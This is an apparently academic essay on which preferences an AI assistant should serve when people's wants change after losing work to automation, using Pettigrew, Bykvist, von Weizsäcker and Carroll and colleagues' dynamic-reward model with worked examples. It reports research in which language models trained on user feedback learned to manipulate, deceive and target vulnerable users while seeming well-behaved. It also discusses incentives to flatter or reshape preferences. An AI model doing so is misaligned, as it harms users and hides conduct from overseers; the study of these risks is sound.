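Scripter (2026) raises a different objection in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, which concerns a period when many people have lost their work to AI and many others still have jobs. He accepts that people can find plenty of meaning elsewhere, perhaps of better kinds. But he argues that what is meaningful to a person depends on their history, so they can't simply exchange one source of meaning for another. Maria spent years learning how to make a joke work in a second language. She could join a choir and come to love it, but singing wouldn't use what she learned or continue what she began in those years.

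This account convincingly explains why the loss is real, but it does not show that Maria's life must be worse overall. A widow may remarry and be very happy, though her second husband doesn't make up for the death of the first. Similarly, Maria might have a life full of meaning and still have lost something that nothing replaced. An assistant that finds her a good choir has helped her, but it would be wrong to assume that the choir makes up for the loss of her career.

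Danaher and Scripter are therefore partly talking about different people. Scripter's argument is strongest for people like Maria and Tom, while Danaher's is strongest for people who never cared much about their jobs, such as many of the quarter in Jacobs's survey who worked mainly for the money, and for people who have not yet built their lives around a career.

### A frustrated wish and a wish that has gone

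The first Tom still wants to be needed and can say so. An assistant could help him look for people who need him, such as a charity that repairs wheelchairs or a neighbour's son who is failing mathematics. It could also make him feel needed by inventing small problems and thanking him for solving them. This would raise his score on a survey of felt meaning, but it wouldn't give him what he wants, because nobody would depend on him.

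The second Tom no longer has this wish, perhaps because he has found a new source of meaning. He might now spend his days sailing and think he used to care too much about being indispensable, as Danaher hopes people will. Or he may have no source of meaning and have stopped minding, because whenever he tried to be useful, someone told him the software had already done the work.

If the wheelchair charity offered the second Tom a place in its workshop, he might say no in either case. The sailor would be turning down something he understands but no longer values. The other Tom might refuse because he assumes the charity doesn't really need him. If it did, and he spent a month there repairing chairs that nobody else could fix, he might want to be needed again.

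## Satisfying the preferences people actually have

On the actual-preference view, an assistant should accept the second Tom's refusal of a place in the wheelchair workshop. He doesn't want to be needed, so finding people who need him would not make him better off. There is a strong case for going by what people actually want, though doing so may seem too trusting given how many ways wants can shrink or fade. The view's most serious difficulty is that people's wants change over time.

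### The case for deferring to people

People usually know their own lives better than anyone else. Maria knows how badly she slept before deadlines and which of her flatmates makes her laugh, while her assistant knows little beyond what she has told it. If it pushed her back to work because unemployment makes the average person less satisfied, it could easily be wrong about her. People also misjudge their own lives, for example how much they would miss a daily routine, but an outsider needs good evidence to judge better.

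Deferring to people's preferences also respects disagreement about what makes a life good. A monk, a surgeon and a father of five may each think the other two are wasting their lives. An AI that served all three would have to take sides or help each live the life he prefers. The economist von Weizsäcker (2013) defends the second approach in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*. He compares a free choice to a vote in a secret ballot, which counts no matter what caused the voter's choice.

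The third argument for deference is that it limits the power of whoever builds the AI. If an AI may set aside people's wants whenever it judges them distorted, its developer gets to decide which wants are distorted. A company might conclude that customers who want to cancel their subscriptions don't understand their own interests. A rule of deference takes that decision away from the company. But the protection is only partial, because a company that can't override people's wants may still be able to change them. Von Weizsäcker describes entrepreneurs who launch products that most people would have rejected beforehand but approve of once they are used to them. He counts this as a strength of markets. An AI developer could do the same and cite the approval as proof that it had served people well.

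The first of these arguments is a reason to think that people's preferences are good evidence of what is good for them, while the other two are reasons to let people decide even when they decide badly. In *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, Vanberg similarly distinguishes between serving people's interests and letting them choose. Someone could therefore reject the actual-preference view, perhaps because of the argument from adaptation, and still want AI to defer to people.

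### Choices, words and feelings

An assistant that defers to Maria must first find out what she wants. It can consider her choices (she hasn't looked at a job advertisement for a year), her statements (she tells friends she is content) and her feelings (she feels calm most evenings), but each can mislead.

People's choices are a poor guide to what they value when they give in to temptation. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Pettigrew (2018) considers someone who values health above pleasure but reaches for another chocolate. Economists often treat this as a brief change of preference. Pettigrew thinks the person's values stay the same while an urge interferes with acting on them, which explains why people feel torn when they are tempted. An AI assistant that learned only from choices would treat the urge as what the person wants.

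What people say can mislead too, because their answers depend on how someone asks and what they are embarrassed to admit.

A preference is satisfied when the world is the way the person wants it to be, even if they never find out. Pettigrew argues that donating to a friend's favourite charity without telling the friend benefits them, even though they feel nothing. If the first Tom's assistant only made him feel needed, he would feel satisfied without his preference being satisfied. An assistant that maximised feelings of satisfaction would therefore not be following the actual-preference view.

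### Why changing wants are a problem even without AI

Even if the assistant reads all this evidence correctly, it still has to decide which preferences to satisfy when a person wants different things at different times. Pettigrew came to this problem while deciding whether to adopt a child, because he knew parenthood might change what he valued.

One of his invented characters, Aneri, must choose between training as a police officer and working in conservation. She values making her own decisions, and conservation would give her more freedom. But people tend to take on the values of their workplace, so if she joined the police, she would probably come to care more about conformity. The police job would then suit her slightly better than conservation suits her now. Nobody is manipulating Aneri, but the rule "give her what she wants" doesn't settle which job she should take, because what she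 wants depends partly on the job.

Richard Brandt, an American utilitarian philosopher, thought that this kind of change undermined the idea of maximising the satisfaction of desires. If someone's desires never changed, we could compare two lives by how well each fulfilled them. If they do change, we need to total the satisfaction across different sets of desires, and Brandt argued that no such total is well defined.

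From the age of 20 to 50, a woman wants to spend her old age by the sea. At 50 she changes her mind and wants to stay in the city near her grandchildren. She retires at 65. If every year of wanting counts equally, the sea is the better choice, because she wanted it for thirty years and the city for only fifteen. If a desire counts only when she still has it as it is fulfilled, the city is better. An instruction to maximise her total satisfaction doesn't specify which rule to use. Brandt concluded that it was better to aim at happiness.

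One way out is to ignore past desires. As Pettigrew reports, Brandt himself thought it would be strange for someone to decide what to do partly on the basis of what he wanted ten years ago. But in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit showed that past desires are not all alike. Someone who wants to go swimming tomorrow usually wants it only if she will still feel like it then. As a young man, Parfit wanted above all to be a poet, even if he later stopped wanting to be one. His later loss of interest therefore didn't cancel that desire, as it would a wish to swim, and he asked whether the desire still gave him a reason to write poems.

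Most people would probably say no. The answer seems less obvious in a case Pettigrew discusses. Bill, a lifelong atheist, is terrified on his deathbed and asks for a priest, though he had always valued facing death without religion. If only present and future desires count, and his have changed, he should have his priest. People who find this uncomfortable may conclude that his past values matter too.

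Pettigrew's own explanation is that Bill's values haven't changed and that terror is interfering with them, as the urge for chocolate did. He contrasts Bill with Brenda, an atheist who converts after being moved by Michelangelo's *Pietà* and is then fatally injured on the way home. Few people would object if Brenda called a priest. The comparison suggests first asking whether Maria has really stopped wanting skilled work or is only too discouraged to pursue it.

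### Weighing past, present and future selves

Pettigrew nevertheless thinks that past values sometimes deserve weight. His example is Blandine, who wanted for years to be a musician. She gave up time with her friends to practise, and to study so that she could support herself if music didn't pay. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music and decided to study physics. She owes her university place partly to the sacrifices her earlier self made for music. Pettigrew compares her to a young woman whose late grandmother gave up a great deal for her education. He thinks it is as reasonable for Blandine to consider what she used to want as it would be for the granddaughter to consider her grandmother's wishes.

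One might object that the grandmother never gave up her wish, whereas Blandine did. Pettigrew replies that we should think of a person as a group of selves who exist at different times. On this view, the earlier Blandine never gave up music, but was replaced by a self who didn't care about it. This reply works less well when people change their minds because they have learned something. If Blandine had joined a band and hated it, her new view would already reflect what was right in the old one.

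Pettigrew proposes that a person decide by taking a weighted average of how their past, present and future selves value each option. The invented figures below apply this to Maria, on a scale from 0 to 10. The future scores come from two possible Marias, each rating the life she would be leading.

| Maria's self | Return to skilled work | Stay and live more comfortably |
|---|---|---|
| Past | 9 | 2 |
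| Present | 3 | 6 |
| Future, after living with the choice | 8 | 7 |

With equal weights, returning to work scores (9 + 3 + 8) ÷ 3, or about 6.7, and staying scores 5. If the past self counts for nothing and the present and future selves count equally, staying wins by 6.5 to 5.5. If the present and future selves split the remaining weight equally, returning to work wins whenever the past self's weight is above one eighth.

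The calculation produces the total Brandt said was missing, but only after someone has chosen the weights. Pettigrew doesn't think rationality dictates them. He suggests giving more weight to selves closely connected with the present self, for example through shared memories or values, or through sacrifices that benefit the present self. This advice is sensible for a person making her own decision but harder to apply to an assistant. A developer who sets the weights is in effect deciding whether Maria should go back to work. If Maria sets them, she will use her present values and may give her past self no weight at all.

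The figures are also comparable only if a 9 from the old Maria means as much as a 9 from the new one. If the old Maria felt more strongly about everything, the calculation would favour her wishes for that reason alone.

### Letting each self judge its own life

Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, offers a way to compare lives without weighing one self against another. He imagines a philosopher who could take a job in Oxford or move to Sweden to play the fiddle, and who would come to prefer whichever life he chose. If his actual preferences determine which life is better, whichever one he chooses will be better, so he would have to know what he was going to do before he could work out what he ought to do.

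Bykvist's solution is to ask how much a person would favour each life while living it, and to ignore what they would think of the lives they didn't lead. His approach can give surprising results. Suppose a woman would rate two lives as follows, where a negative number means that she dislikes the life and zero means that she doesn't care either way:

| | Her rating of life A | Her rating of life B |
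|---|---|---|
| If she leads life A | 0 | −2 |
| If she leads life B | 8 | 6 |

Suppose someone would prefer life A to life B whichever one she led, but would be indifferent to A while living it and would like B while living it. Bykvist says B is better for her. This is persuasive if life B would make her more enthusiastic about everything. It would be odd to give her a life she is indifferent to just because, if she were more enthusiastic, she would like that life even more than B.

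In Maria's case, Bykvist's method uses only the bottom row of the earlier table, and favours returning to work by 8 to 7. But if her assistant raised the 7 to a 9 by encouraging simple tastes that are cheap to satisfy, it would have made staying better for her. Bykvist admits that his theory doesn't cover creating new desires and then satisfying them, or conflicts between desires at different times.

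Asking people for their approval afterwards has the same problem. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) raises a worry about governments that steer people's choices and justify it by pointing out that people are glad in the end. People may be glad only because the policy changed their values.

### Easy wants and hard wants

Giving people wants that are easy to satisfy often takes fewer resources than satisfying the ones they already have. Bykvist describes an absurd case: if people benefit whenever they get something they want, someone without a headache could improve her life by acquiring an extra wish not to have one. His solution is to count only things that people feel positively about, since most people feel neutral about not having a headache. But this would not rule out Maria's assistant making her fond of free podcasts, because she would then feel positively about them.

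In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, Fehige (1998) gives a more general answer, known as antifrustrationism. He argues that frustrated preferences make things worse, but that having a satisfied preference is no better than not having the preference at all. On this view, the assistant would make things no better by creating a taste for podcasts and supplying them.

But an AI could also reduce frustration by removing wants. The first Tom wants to be needed and isn't. If satisfied wishes and absent wishes are equally good, finding people who need him is no better than getting him to stop caring, which may be much easier. On that view, someone who wanted nothing would also be better off than someone who had raised children and written books but failed to learn the piano.

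A defender of Fehige could reply that Tom's old wish still counts after it has gone, as Parfit's wish to be a poet might. Removing the wish would then leave it frustrated for ever. This reply would protect Tom, but it brings back the problem of how much weight to give past desires.

The other answer is to give an AI no credit for satisfying wants that it induced. This would remove the incentive to create a fondness for podcasts, but the rule has faults of its own:

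- It penalises good influence. If Maria's assistant revived her interest in translation and then found her work, it would get no credit for the job. A tutor who taught a child to love reading would get none for supplying books.
- It overlooks wants that somebody else changed. Translation software and a smaller income lowered Maria's expectations, so an assistant from another company could take full credit for satisfying what was left.
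- It doesn't stop an AI from removing wants, unless the rule also counts the wants people have lost.

Applying the rule also requires knowing what Maria would have wanted without the assistant, and nobody can observe that. And her wants matter to her however she came by them, so an assistant that ignored some of them because it had caused them would be neglecting the person it was meant to serve.

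### When a series of improvements cannot go in a circle

Economists have a version of this problem because they judge an economy by people's preferences while the economy changes those preferences. Von Weizsäcker compares this to measuring a table with a ruler whose length depends on the table. He thinks the ruler can still be useful if we know how its length changes.

Von Weizsäcker's answer depends on people favouring the state they are already in. More exactly, if someone used to state *x* would prefer *y*, she must still prefer *y* to *x* once she is used to *y*. He calls such preferences adaptive, using the term more broadly than Elster or Khader to include people who get used to something better.

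Suppose a woman living in Berlin rates Berlin at 5 and Paris at 6. She moves to Paris, gets used to it and now rates it at 7. Moving on to Rome would be an improvement only if she rated Rome above 7, say at 8. Moving back to Berlin would then be an improvement only if she rated Berlin above 8. But on von Weizsäcker's assumption, nobody rates a place more highly than someone who is used to it, and she rated Berlin at only 5 when she was used to it. Her score rises with every improvement, so a series of improvements can never take her back to where she started.

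This simple proof assumes that her scores mean the same thing before and after she changes. Von Weizsäcker's main theorem drops that assumption but needs others, including that preferences have no sudden jumps and that people always prefer more of everything. A bias towards the present state cannot by itself stop someone from going in a circle. In his example with three options, someone used to A likes B best, someone used to B likes C best, and someone used to C likes A best. She would never want to undo her latest move, but three moves would take her back to where she began.

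His earlier paper, *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (2005), contrasts adaptive preferences with "anti-adaptive" ones, which make people value what they have left behind. Another of Bykvist's examples fits this description. A man would want to be single if he married, and to be married if he stayed single. An AI could help him marry and divorce repeatedly for years, with his full agreement at every step, and never make his life better.

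Where the theorem holds, economists can rank states without choosing between old and new preferences. One state ranks above another if a chain of improvements leads from the second to the first, in which case no chain can lead back.

Maria did not reach the shared flat through improvements, because as a translator she would have refused to halve her income. The flat therefore doesn't rank higher just because she now accepts the lower income. But if she would now refuse her old life too, each life looks better to someone who is used to it. Von Weizsäcker doubts that anyone can compare two such states directly.

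Her assistant could look for a chain of small steps instead. It might offer her one leaflet to translate, then a regular client, then a short trip abroad, and stop if she said no. If she welcomed each step and ended up with something like her old life, that life would rank above the flat. This is the most useful idea his theory offers an assistant, because it could help Maria recover what she lost without overriding her present wishes. But if she refused the leaflet, the assistant would learn very little, since another first step might have worked.

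The theorem may not apply to Maria. It assumes she would always prefer more of everything, but she says she wants little. Her old life also offered more money but probably less free time, so it did not have more of everything. And in the basic model, people's preferences change only because of what they have consumed, whereas Maria's may have changed because she lost hope.

Vanberg raises two further objections. People can slide into heavy drinking or smoking through steps that each seem like an improvement at the time, so the end of such a chain isn't always better for them. And if a welfare economist knows that one state ranks above another, that could seem to justify forcing people straight into the higher-ranked state, as a parent might force a child to learn the piano. The small steps are acceptable because Maria can refuse them, and the ranking alone doesn't protect her right to refuse.

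### Maria and Tom under past, present and future preferences

An assistant that follows the actual-preference view would give different help depending on which preferences it counted.

| Case | Past preferences | Present preferences | Future preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | Help her return to skilled work | Make her current life more comfortable | Depend on which life she gets used to |
| Tom still wants to be needed | Find people who need him | Find people who need him | Depend on whether the wish lasts |
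| Tom has stopped wanting to be needed | Find people who need him | Leave him to his other interests | Depend on whether being needed would revive the wish |

The first Tom is the easiest case because his past and present preferences agree. If he wants to keep his wish to be needed, those preferences also give him some protection against an assistant that would remove the wish rather than satisfy it. But he may want to lose the wish. Pettigrew describes a man called Giang who values seriousness but would like to value it a little less, so he considers spending more time with a light-hearted friend. If Tom similarly asked for help to stop minding that nobody needs him, the actual-preference view would favour helping him. The assistant would be wrong to assume that he wanted this just because it was easier than satisfying the wish.

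The second Tom is a harder case because he might be the happy sailor or the man who got discouraged and gave up. If only present preferences count, the assistant will leave both men alone. If past preferences count heavily, it will keep suggesting the wheelchair workshop to both, which would reasonably annoy the sailor. Any fixed weight on past preferences that helps the discouraged man will also bother the sailor, because both used to want the same thing and no longer do. To treat them differently, the assistant would need to know why each man's preferences changed.

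For Maria, much depends on when the assistant asks what she wants. If it had served her since before she lost her work, it could have followed her wishes every day, never tried to change them, and still ended up helping her settle into a life she had originally wanted to avoid.

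## A formal model of assistance to people whose preferences change

Predicting the effects of a rule such as "follow Maria's present wishes" requires a model in which her assistant's actions affect what she wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues built such a model in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) and used it to compare eight rules for choosing which preferences an AI should serve. They found that each rule either rewards the AI for influence that people may not want or makes it so cautious that it may do nothing.

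### States, actions and people who change

Engineers often describe an AI's task as a Markov decision process. The world is in some state s, the AI takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state s′. A reward function R(s, a, s′) scores that step. Training searches for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the total score. The reward function represents what people want and never changes.

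Carroll and colleagues let it change. Their version, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, has five parts:

- **S**, the states the world can be in, such as Maria having a client or not.
- **A**, the actions open to the AI.
- **Θ**, the states the person can be in. Each state θ includes everything that affects how they judge outcomes, such as their preferences, beliefs and mood.
- **Rθ(s, a, s′)**, the score that a person in state θ gives to a step.
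- **T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)**, the probability that action a moves the world to s′ and the person to θ′.

A person in one state can score steps they live through in another. For example, a man who has quit smoking can score the years when he smoked, and his earlier self could have scored the years after he quit. The two selves may disagree about the scores for both periods.

Suppose Maria has just lost her work and still wants it back. Once a year for five years, her assistant either helps her return to skilled work, makes her life more comfortable or does nothing. She can be in only two states, aspiring or contented. These are invented scores for one year of each action:

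| | Help | Comfort | Inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspiring Maria's score | 4 | −2 | −3 |
| Contented Maria's score | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Maria's state the next year | Aspiring | Contented | Contented |

Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best by the scores of every state the person could reach. Maria's situation is ambiguous because helping every year is best by aspiring Maria's scores, with a total of 20, while providing comfort every year is best by contented Maria's scores, with a total of 30.

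Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with how θ would develop if the AI always did nothing, which they call the natural reward evolution. A policy influences the person if it makes θ develop differently. A rule creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is best under that rule influences the person. This definition includes side effects, so it can apply even when the AI isn't trying to change anyone.

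If Maria's assistant does nothing, she is aspiring in the first year and contented in the other four. The same happens if the assistant comforts her every year. By this definition, the assistant influences Maria if it helps her back to work but not if it helps her settle for less.

### Counting the scores people give at the time or at the end

Carroll and colleagues call their eight rules "objectives". The real-time objective adds up the scores a person gives each step while living through it. In symbols, the AI maximises Σ Rθₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), where θₜ is the person's state at step t. Most of the other objectives replace θₜ with a different θ.

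Under real-time reward, choosing comfort every year earns −2 in the first year, when Maria is aspiring, and 6 in each of the next four years, when she is contented, for a total of 22. Choosing help every year earns 4 in each of the five years, for a total of 20. By this measure, the assistant should disappoint Maria in the first year because she will then become easier to please.

Recommender systems that learn from clicks over a long period have a similar objective. In one example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show a man conspiracy theories. He values the first at −100, but it makes him a believer, and he values each later one at 100. If the system leaves him alone, he values each step at 10. Over three steps, the total is 100 if the system converts him and 30 if it leaves him alone.

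Real-time reward can even favour an action that the person always opposes. In another example, a person scores inaction 5 and influence 0 before the AI changes them, and inaction 25 and influence 20 afterwards. Both before and after the change, they prefer that the AI do nothing. But over five steps, doing nothing earns 25, while influencing them for four steps and then doing nothing earns 85, because the changed person gives both actions higher scores.

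Bykvist might welcome that change if it really made the person more enthusiastic about life. But the person may only have started using bigger numbers. A small change in scores would also reverse Maria's result. If contented Maria gave comfort 5 instead of 6, comfort every year would total 18 and help would win. Aspiring Maria could also protect herself by exaggerating her dislike of comfort, and contented Maria could then exaggerate in the other direction.

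Final reward scores every year by the person's state at the end. Comfort every year now earns 30, because aspiring Maria's −2 no longer counts, and help every year earns 20. An assistant that planned only one year ahead would still choose comfort, by 6 to 4. This objective gives an AI the most freedom to influence people, because the AI can ignore any objection that it later removes.

Carroll and colleagues think the standard way of training chatbots resembles final reward. People judge an answer after reading it, so the chatbot can do well by winning them over as they read, perhaps by flattering them or leaving something out. Williams and Carroll (2024) tested a related risk in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2 per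 cent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving well with everyone else. A company that checked only average behaviour could easily miss this, though real users may be harder to fool than simulated ones.

### Fixing in advance whose scores count

Initial reward uses the scores of the person as they were at the start, θ₀. Aspiring Maria would score all five years, so the assistant helps her every year and earns 20. An AI that maximizes initial reward may have a reason to stop people from changing. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They imagine a therapy chatbot that learns the preferences of a man who endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns even if he was about to question them.

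An assistant that maximizes a person's initial reward can also lead them to stop wanting what they first wanted. Carroll and colleagues adapt Parfit's example of a would-be poet so that the man will hate writing poems once he starts. An assistant that served his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him writing, however miserable he became.

Under privileged reward, the developer chooses one state, θ*, as the right one to judge from. The assistant helps Maria every year if θ* is aspiring and comforts her every year if θ* is contented. θ* could also be a state that nobody ever reaches, such as that of a person who knows everything relevant, as in the coherent extrapolated volition proposal. This objective is sound if the developer chooses θ* well, but the model includes no method for choosing it.

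Carroll and colleagues show that no formula that uses only the scores and transitions can match many people's judgments about both Bob and a second person, Diana. Diana is lying on the sofa scrolling through her phone and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her. If it nudges her anyway, she becomes energetic and is glad it did. Her scores are exactly the same as Bob's, with exercise in place of conspiracy theories, yet many people would side with the energetic Diana and with the Bob who had never believed in conspiracies.

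The two contented Toms raise the same difficulty. The happy sailor and the discouraged man could agree on the score of every option, and the model would then treat them alike unless θ also recorded why each had changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) describes a similar ambiguity in real data. Some participants made more consistent moral choices in later sessions but took fewer features of each case into account. An AI should follow their later choices if they had worked out what they thought, but not if they had stopped considering some of what was in front of them.

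### Comparing the assistant with doing nothing

The remaining objectives, apart from one that ignores the future, try to limit influence by using inaction as a baseline.

The natural shifts reward scores each year by the state the person would have been in if the AI had done nothing, so aspiring Maria scores the first year and contented Maria scores the other four. The best policy is to help in the first year and provide comfort after that, which earns 4 in the first year and 24 over the other four, for a total of 28. But the real Maria is still aspiring after a year of help. In the second year, her assistant stops helping and starts finding her cheap things to do at the weekend, because she would have liked that if she had given up.

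Constrained real-time reward adds up the scores people give at the time, but allows only policies that leave θ to develop as it naturally would. For Maria, this rules out help in the first four years, since help would keep her aspiring. The best allowed policy is comfort every year, which scores 22. In most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues tried, the only optimal policy under this objective was to do nothing. Both objectives also prevent an AI from deliberately helping people become better than they would without it, which is often the purpose of a tutor or therapist.

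Carroll and colleagues' own proposal allows influence if every possible version of the person would accept it. They call a policy unambiguously desirable if its total is at least as high as that of doing nothing under every θ. They compare this to Pettigrew's suggestion that a government's nudge should have people's approval both before and after it changes them.

Aspiring Maria would score five years of inaction at −15, and contented Maria would score them at 15. Aspiring Maria scores no policy below −15, so only contented Maria's total restricts the assistant. If the assistant helps for h years and provides comfort for the rest, contented Maria's total is h + 6(5 − h), or 30 − 5h. This is at least 15 only if h is 3 or less, so the assistant may help Maria in at most three of the five years.

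The full objective, ParetoUD, also rules out an acceptable policy if another acceptable one would be better for some θ and no worse for any. This excludes years of inaction, because both Marias prefer comfort to inaction. The assistant can still give anywhere from zero to three years of help, in any order, and ParetoUD doesn't determine how many. Carroll and colleagues leave open whether there is a fair way to divide the gains between a person's different selves.

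The proposal works well when the different selves agree about something important. One of the paper's examples is Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor the cook and Taylor the teacher would each prefer their own career, but both think staying stuck would be worst, so the AI may encourage either. In Bob's case the two selves agree on nothing, so the AI may only leave him alone.

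### How far ahead the assistant plans

The results also depend on how many years the assistant considers. Under real-time reward, H years of help earn 4H, and H years of comfort earn 6H − 8. Help earns more over three years (12 versus 10), the two are equal over four years (16 each), and comfort earns more over five.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result about people who can change once and never change back. If changing them raises the best long-run average score the AI can earn, and the AI plans far enough ahead, then every best policy under real-time reward will change them. This is because the AI loses points only while bringing about the change and gains from it at every later step. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to Maria, who can change back, but her first bad year has the same effect.

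A developer might therefore prefer an AI that plans only a short way ahead. An assistant that planned three years ahead and replanned every year would always help Maria. Someone who shortened the planning period just to save computing power would thereby decide whether she went back to work.

But planning over a short horizon causes problems too. A system that optimizes only for the next click will choose misleading headlines, even if they eventually drive readers away. YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid this. A longer horizon can thus help a system account for the harmful effects of its influence, but it can also make new kinds of influence possible, such as slowly building up an addiction.

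Myopic reward, the eighth objective, considers only the current step. It leads the assistant to help Maria every year, because aspiring Maria likes help best and help keeps her aspiring. If she had been contented at the start, the assistant would have provided comfort every year instead. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) warns that an assistant that gratifies immediate wants may only shallowly satisfy a user's need to feel competent.

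Systems that look myopic may not be. Carroll and colleagues consider a video service that picks one video at a time, each to maximise the length of the whole viewing session. If engineers keep retraining it on the results, it can still end up with the same policy as a system that plans ahead.

### When the economy has already changed the person

Carroll and colleagues want an AI system to leave people at least as well off as they would be if it didn't exist. Inaction is a sensible baseline for Bob, because he stays as he was. But if Maria's assistant does nothing, she is still in an economy where other AI systems have taken her work, so her baseline is not AI-free. She gives up within a year, and this counts as natural in the model.

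A different baseline is the working life Maria would have had without automation. Suppose she would have remained aspiring for all five years, and that each Maria would score a year of that life the same as a year of help. Aspiring Maria would then give the baseline 20, and contented Maria would give it 5. The three objectives that use a baseline now give different results:

- Under natural shifts reward, aspiring Maria scores every year, so help every year is best, with 20.
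- Under constrained real-time reward, Maria has to stay aspiring, which requires help in each of the first four years. She is still aspiring in the fifth and likes help best, so the assistant helps then too.
- Unambiguous desirability requires at least 20 from aspiring Maria. Only help every year earns that much, and it also earns the necessary 5 from contented Maria.

| Objective | Baseline: the assistant does nothing | Baseline: Maria's working life |
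|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Comfort every year | Comfort every year |
| Final reward | Comfort every year | Comfort every year |
| Initial reward | Help every year | Help every year |
| Myopic reward | Help every year | Help every year |
| Privileged reward | Depends on the chosen θ* | Depends on the chosen θ* |
| Natural shifts reward | Help once, then comfort | Help every year |
| Constrained real-time reward | Comfort every year | Help every year |
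| ParetoUD | Help in at most three years, otherwise comfort | Help every year |

The definition of influence also gives the opposite result. With Maria's working life as the baseline, comfort changes what she wants and help does not. The baseline alone accounts for the difference, because Maria, the assistant and its actions are the same as before.

The choice of baseline matters even more if the assistant arrives two years late, when Maria is already contented. With inaction as the baseline, initial reward, myopic reward and natural shifts reward now also lead to comfort every year. Only a privileged θ* with aspiring preferences would require any help, though ParetoUD would still allow up to three years of it. With her working life as the baseline, natural shifts reward and ParetoUD still lead to help every year. Constrained real-time reward has no solution, because she has already changed.

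Research on preventing AI systems from causing unwanted side effects ran into the baseline problem earlier. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) compares three baselines:

- **The starting state.** An AI that tries to keep everything as it was will interfere with changes it didn't cause. Maria's assistant might try to stop her from falling in love with teaching.
- **Inaction from the start.** This avoids such interference, but the AI may try to undo its own good work. After finding Maria a client, the assistant could get closer to the baseline by losing the client again.
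- **Inaction at the latest step only.** This removes the reason to undo earlier work, because the comparison starts from the present situation.

None of these baselines goes back to a time before the AI arrived, so none could include the working life Maria lost. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) adds that inaction isn't always safe. For example, a self-driving car that suddenly does nothing on a motorway is dangerous.

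*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) builds on the dynamic-reward model but argues that ParetoUD is too conservative. It would let an AI influence people's preferences, with limits on the total change and on the change at any one step. Both are measured against a baseline that suits the situation. For an AI tutor, the baseline might be a human tutor. The paper also proposes that the AI avoid worsening factual errors that shape people's preferences, and keep people's options open when it is unsure what they want.

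The effect of a limit on influence still depends on the baseline. Suppose Maria's assistant follows real-time reward but may make her differ from the baseline in at most two of the five years. If the baseline is inaction, comfort every year is still best and never makes her differ from the baseline. If the baseline is her working life, comfort every year would make her differ from it in four years, which exceeds the limit, so help every year becomes the best policy. Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline without intervention is inadequate when people's existing preferences reflect harm such as discrimination or addiction.

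The working-life baseline also has weaknesses, since even without automation, Maria's agency might have closed or she might have grown tired of translating. Social media researchers disagree about which baseline to use even in a much simpler case, measuring how an algorithm influences users. Some compare the algorithm with a feed in date order, some with random recommendations and some with having no platform at all.

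Maria's old life may also be out of reach. Suppose hardly anyone hires translators any more, and aspiring Maria scores a year of help at 1 because most of her applications fail. Natural shifts and constrained real-time reward would still lead the assistant to help every year, which would keep her hoping for five years with little success. No policy would be unambiguously desirable, because none could reach the 20 that aspiring Maria gives her old life. When inaction is the baseline, at least one policy always meets this standard, because the assistant can choose to do nothing.

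### Assistants that hold on to old values

If many assistants kept people attached to what they wanted before the economy changed, a whole society might adapt more slowly. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) simulates 1,000 people, each with a personal assistant, in an environment where the most suitable values drift over time. People learn from the environment and from their neighbours, but their assistants pull them back towards a picture of their values based partly on the past.

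If the environment drifts steadily, a single person's values lag behind it in the long run by (α + λ) / (λw) steps, where α is how strongly the assistant pulls on those values, λ is how fast it updates its picture of the person, and w is how fast the person learns from the environment. With the simulation's default settings of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05, the lag is 40 steps. Without the assistant's pull, it would be 20 steps.

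The person may not notice, because the assistant's picture of them stays only 1/λ, or 10, steps behind however hard it pulls, and so still seems accurate. People whose assistants pulled strongly also took longer to recover from a sudden shock, though assistants that updated faster reduced the delay. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that assistants should adapt as people and conditions change.

This is a good reason not to tie an assistant permanently to what Maria wanted before she lost her job. But the simulation measures how well people are doing by how closely their values fit the environment. In a new environment with little skilled work, Maria would count as having adapted well if she quickly stopped wanting such work, and an assistant that helped her keep hoping for it would count as holding her back. Tomašev and colleagues say they are not making ethical claims, and they accept that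 people are sometimes right to resist social change.

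## Satisfying the preferences people would have if better informed

An assistant that has to choose between Maria's old wishes and her new ones could ask which are better informed. On the informed-preference view, the assistant should serve the preferences Maria would have if she knew the facts and reasoned well, even if she has never had them. In the formal model of Carroll and colleagues, the developer would privilege the scores of an informed Maria. This seems fairer than privileging her earlier or later self, because the fact that a preference rests on a mistake is a better reason to set it aside than when she held it. But Maria may have changed her mind without making a mistake.

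### Harsanyi, Brandt and Railton on informed preferences

A post on the forum LessWrong, co-written by the user crazy88, describes a man who wants to drink from a glass because he thinks it contains water, but it contains bleach. Handing him the glass would satisfy his preference without helping him. People can also fail to want things that would be good for them. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, imagines having no desire for pineapple because he has never tasted it, although he would love it.

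The economist John Harsanyi (1982) dealt with such cases by counting only the preferences a person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in the state of mind that best supports rational choice.

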